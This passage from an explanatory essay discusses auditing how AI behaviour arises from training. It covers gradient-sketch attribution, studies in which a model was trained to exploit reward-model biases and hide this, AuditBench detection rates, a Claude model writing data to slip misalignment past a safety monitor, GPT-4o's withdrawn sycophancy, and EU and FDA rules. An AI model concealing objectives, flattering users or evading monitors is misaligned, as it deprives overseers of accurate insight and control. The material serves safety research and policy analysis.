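To score a sketch, however, the auditor has to compute the target's gradient, ideally with the parameters the policy had at the time, and compress it in exactly the same way. Checkpoints of those parameters take more storage than the sketches. For BehaviorTrace, sketches of all 16,000 rollouts would take about 4 GB, while checkpoints at each of the 1,000 steps would take about 6 TB. Most developers would have to save checkpoints less often and accept less accurate scores.

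Text takes little space by comparison, since a billion tokens at 4 bytes each come to 4 GB. Privacy is a harder problem than storage because rollouts from live use contain people's conversations and code, which the developer may have promised to delete. If the developer deleted the text but kept the sketches, an auditor could still rank the rollouts but couldn't read the top-ranked ones.

### Does access to training data help auditors?

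Outside auditors often see none of these records. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

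The best-known evidence that more access helps is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

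That is encouraging, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result how much the data contributed. Only one team had neither, and it might have failed for other reasons. The task also suited text search unusually well because the training data contained documents that explicitly described the biases. A log of rollouts and rewards contains no description of what the policy is learning from them.

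Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B but did not repeat the contest between teams. They used DPO instead of the original's reinforcement learning. Questioning was less effective on their model. Asking the original model to continue a third-person text about an AI assistant had revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but this technique almost never worked on the new one. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that was active when the model exploited various biases, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether a team would have understood what the feature meant.

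How a model learned a behaviour affects how easily an auditor can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses. These included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to complete. With that tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the models had learned from example conversations.

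Reinforcement learning is closer to the example conversations, because the policy learns from its own behaviour rather than from a description of it. That makes the original contest a favourable case. None of the 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench* included the training data, so the study doesn't show whether the data would have helped with the harder models. Some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but didn't improve the agent's results, because the agent rarely used them, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. Attribution tools could fail in the same ways.

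Fully open training lets an investigator rerun the training with changes, which is more useful than having more data. Because Ai2's whole pipeline is public, Goodfire's researchers could change one component, retrain, and compare the result with the official model on the same tests. A company could privately give a trusted auditor the same access. Ai2 has an interest in promoting openness, but the evidence on attribution scores is consistent with its argument that an investigator needs to repeat the training as well as read the data. However, Goodfire still lists extending the method to live training runs as future work, and even with a public pipeline, an investigator can't recreate the users whose reactions trained a deployed model.

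Reading the data can also miss harmful examples that look harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The monitor resembled those Anthropic uses on real training data, but Claude could practise against it, which made the test harder for the monitor than ordinary screening. A clean screening result is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe. In principle, attribution could help, because it starts from the trained model's behaviour and doesn't require the text to look suspicious. However, nobody has shown that it can find data written to evade a monitor.

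### What do the rules require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US rules for medical devices require a developer to trace a change in behaviour to the training signal that caused it.

The closest provision is the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, which requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that could create a risk or a "substantial modification", and support monitoring after release. The article does not mention rewards, training data or checkpoints. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says current logs consist mainly of inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Such a log could show when a system began to behave differently, and under which version, but not why. *Record keeping*, an engineering guide, says the Act doesn't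 specify what data to record, and suggests tracking training data as one way to meet Article 12.

The Act anticipates systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification is a change after release that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. It normally triggers a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes that the developer specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Recital 128 adds that the developer must have assessed them at that time.

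So if a company planned for its system to become more accurate through use, it would not need a new assessment for each improvement. If the system also learned to flatter its users, that change would fall outside the plan, and the company would have to check whether it affected compliance. For that, the company would need to know what changed and by how much, but not which feedback caused it. *Recital 155* gives the risks from systems that keep learning as one reason for monitoring after release, but it too is about finding and correcting problems.

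These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recital to the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Continued training that the developer had planned and documented would therefore probably not bring an older system under the rules. Most general chatbots and coding assistants are not high-risk systems.

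Under the same regulation, the EU's AI Office can demand access and explanations for the systems it supervises, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. A retention order could preserve training records, so it could matter more to an investigator than the logging duty. But it can't recover rollouts that the company has already deleted or reward scores it never saved.

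The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-based medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each. The FDA's guidance, first finalised in December 2024, recommends describing how the maker will collect new training data and retrain the model. It also recommends comparing the device with and without each change, and considering the combined effect of all of them. Following this advice could reveal which planned change made a device worse, but this attribution is coarse because it wouldn't identify the training examples or labels behind the problem.

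### The case for testing and rollback

A company with a limited safety budget might reasonably spend it on release tests and rollback instead of attribution. Release tests can stop a bad version before anyone uses it, and rollback can remove one that gets through, and neither requires knowing what caused the problem. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, without having established which change was to blame, and its users were better off than if it had waited.

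Wrong attribution can also do harm by misdirecting the repair, as Nautiyal warns. A developer might remove a useful reward, see the behaviour decline for an unrelated reason, and stop looking for the cause. Or the developer might delete thousands of flagged examples to little effect, as Rosser and Lee often did. Developers should not use an influence score to choose what to remove until it has passed basic checks, such as a comparison with gradient size alone.

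This is a reason to roll back first, but rollback is a weaker remedy when training continues. In the example of a behaviour that grows by 3% per release, restoring the version from three weeks earlier would also discard three weeks of improvements. If training then resumed with the same reward and similar users, the behaviour would return on about the same schedule. Release tests might not prevent this, because each new version would look almost identical to the last. To keep the behaviour from returning, the developer has to change the training, which requires some idea of the cause.

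Continued training also lets the developer test that idea. The developer can split the current model into two branches, train one with the suspected reward and one without it, and let each serve its own randomly chosen group of users. Because each branch gathers its own data, the comparison includes the effects of users' reactions. If only the branch with the reward keeps getting worse, the reward is still causing the behaviour. The experiment can't establish what caused the original rise, and for a harmful behaviour it would have to run in simulation or with few users. It is also slow, since at 3% per release the branches would differ by only about a third after ten releases, and by a factor of ten after 78.
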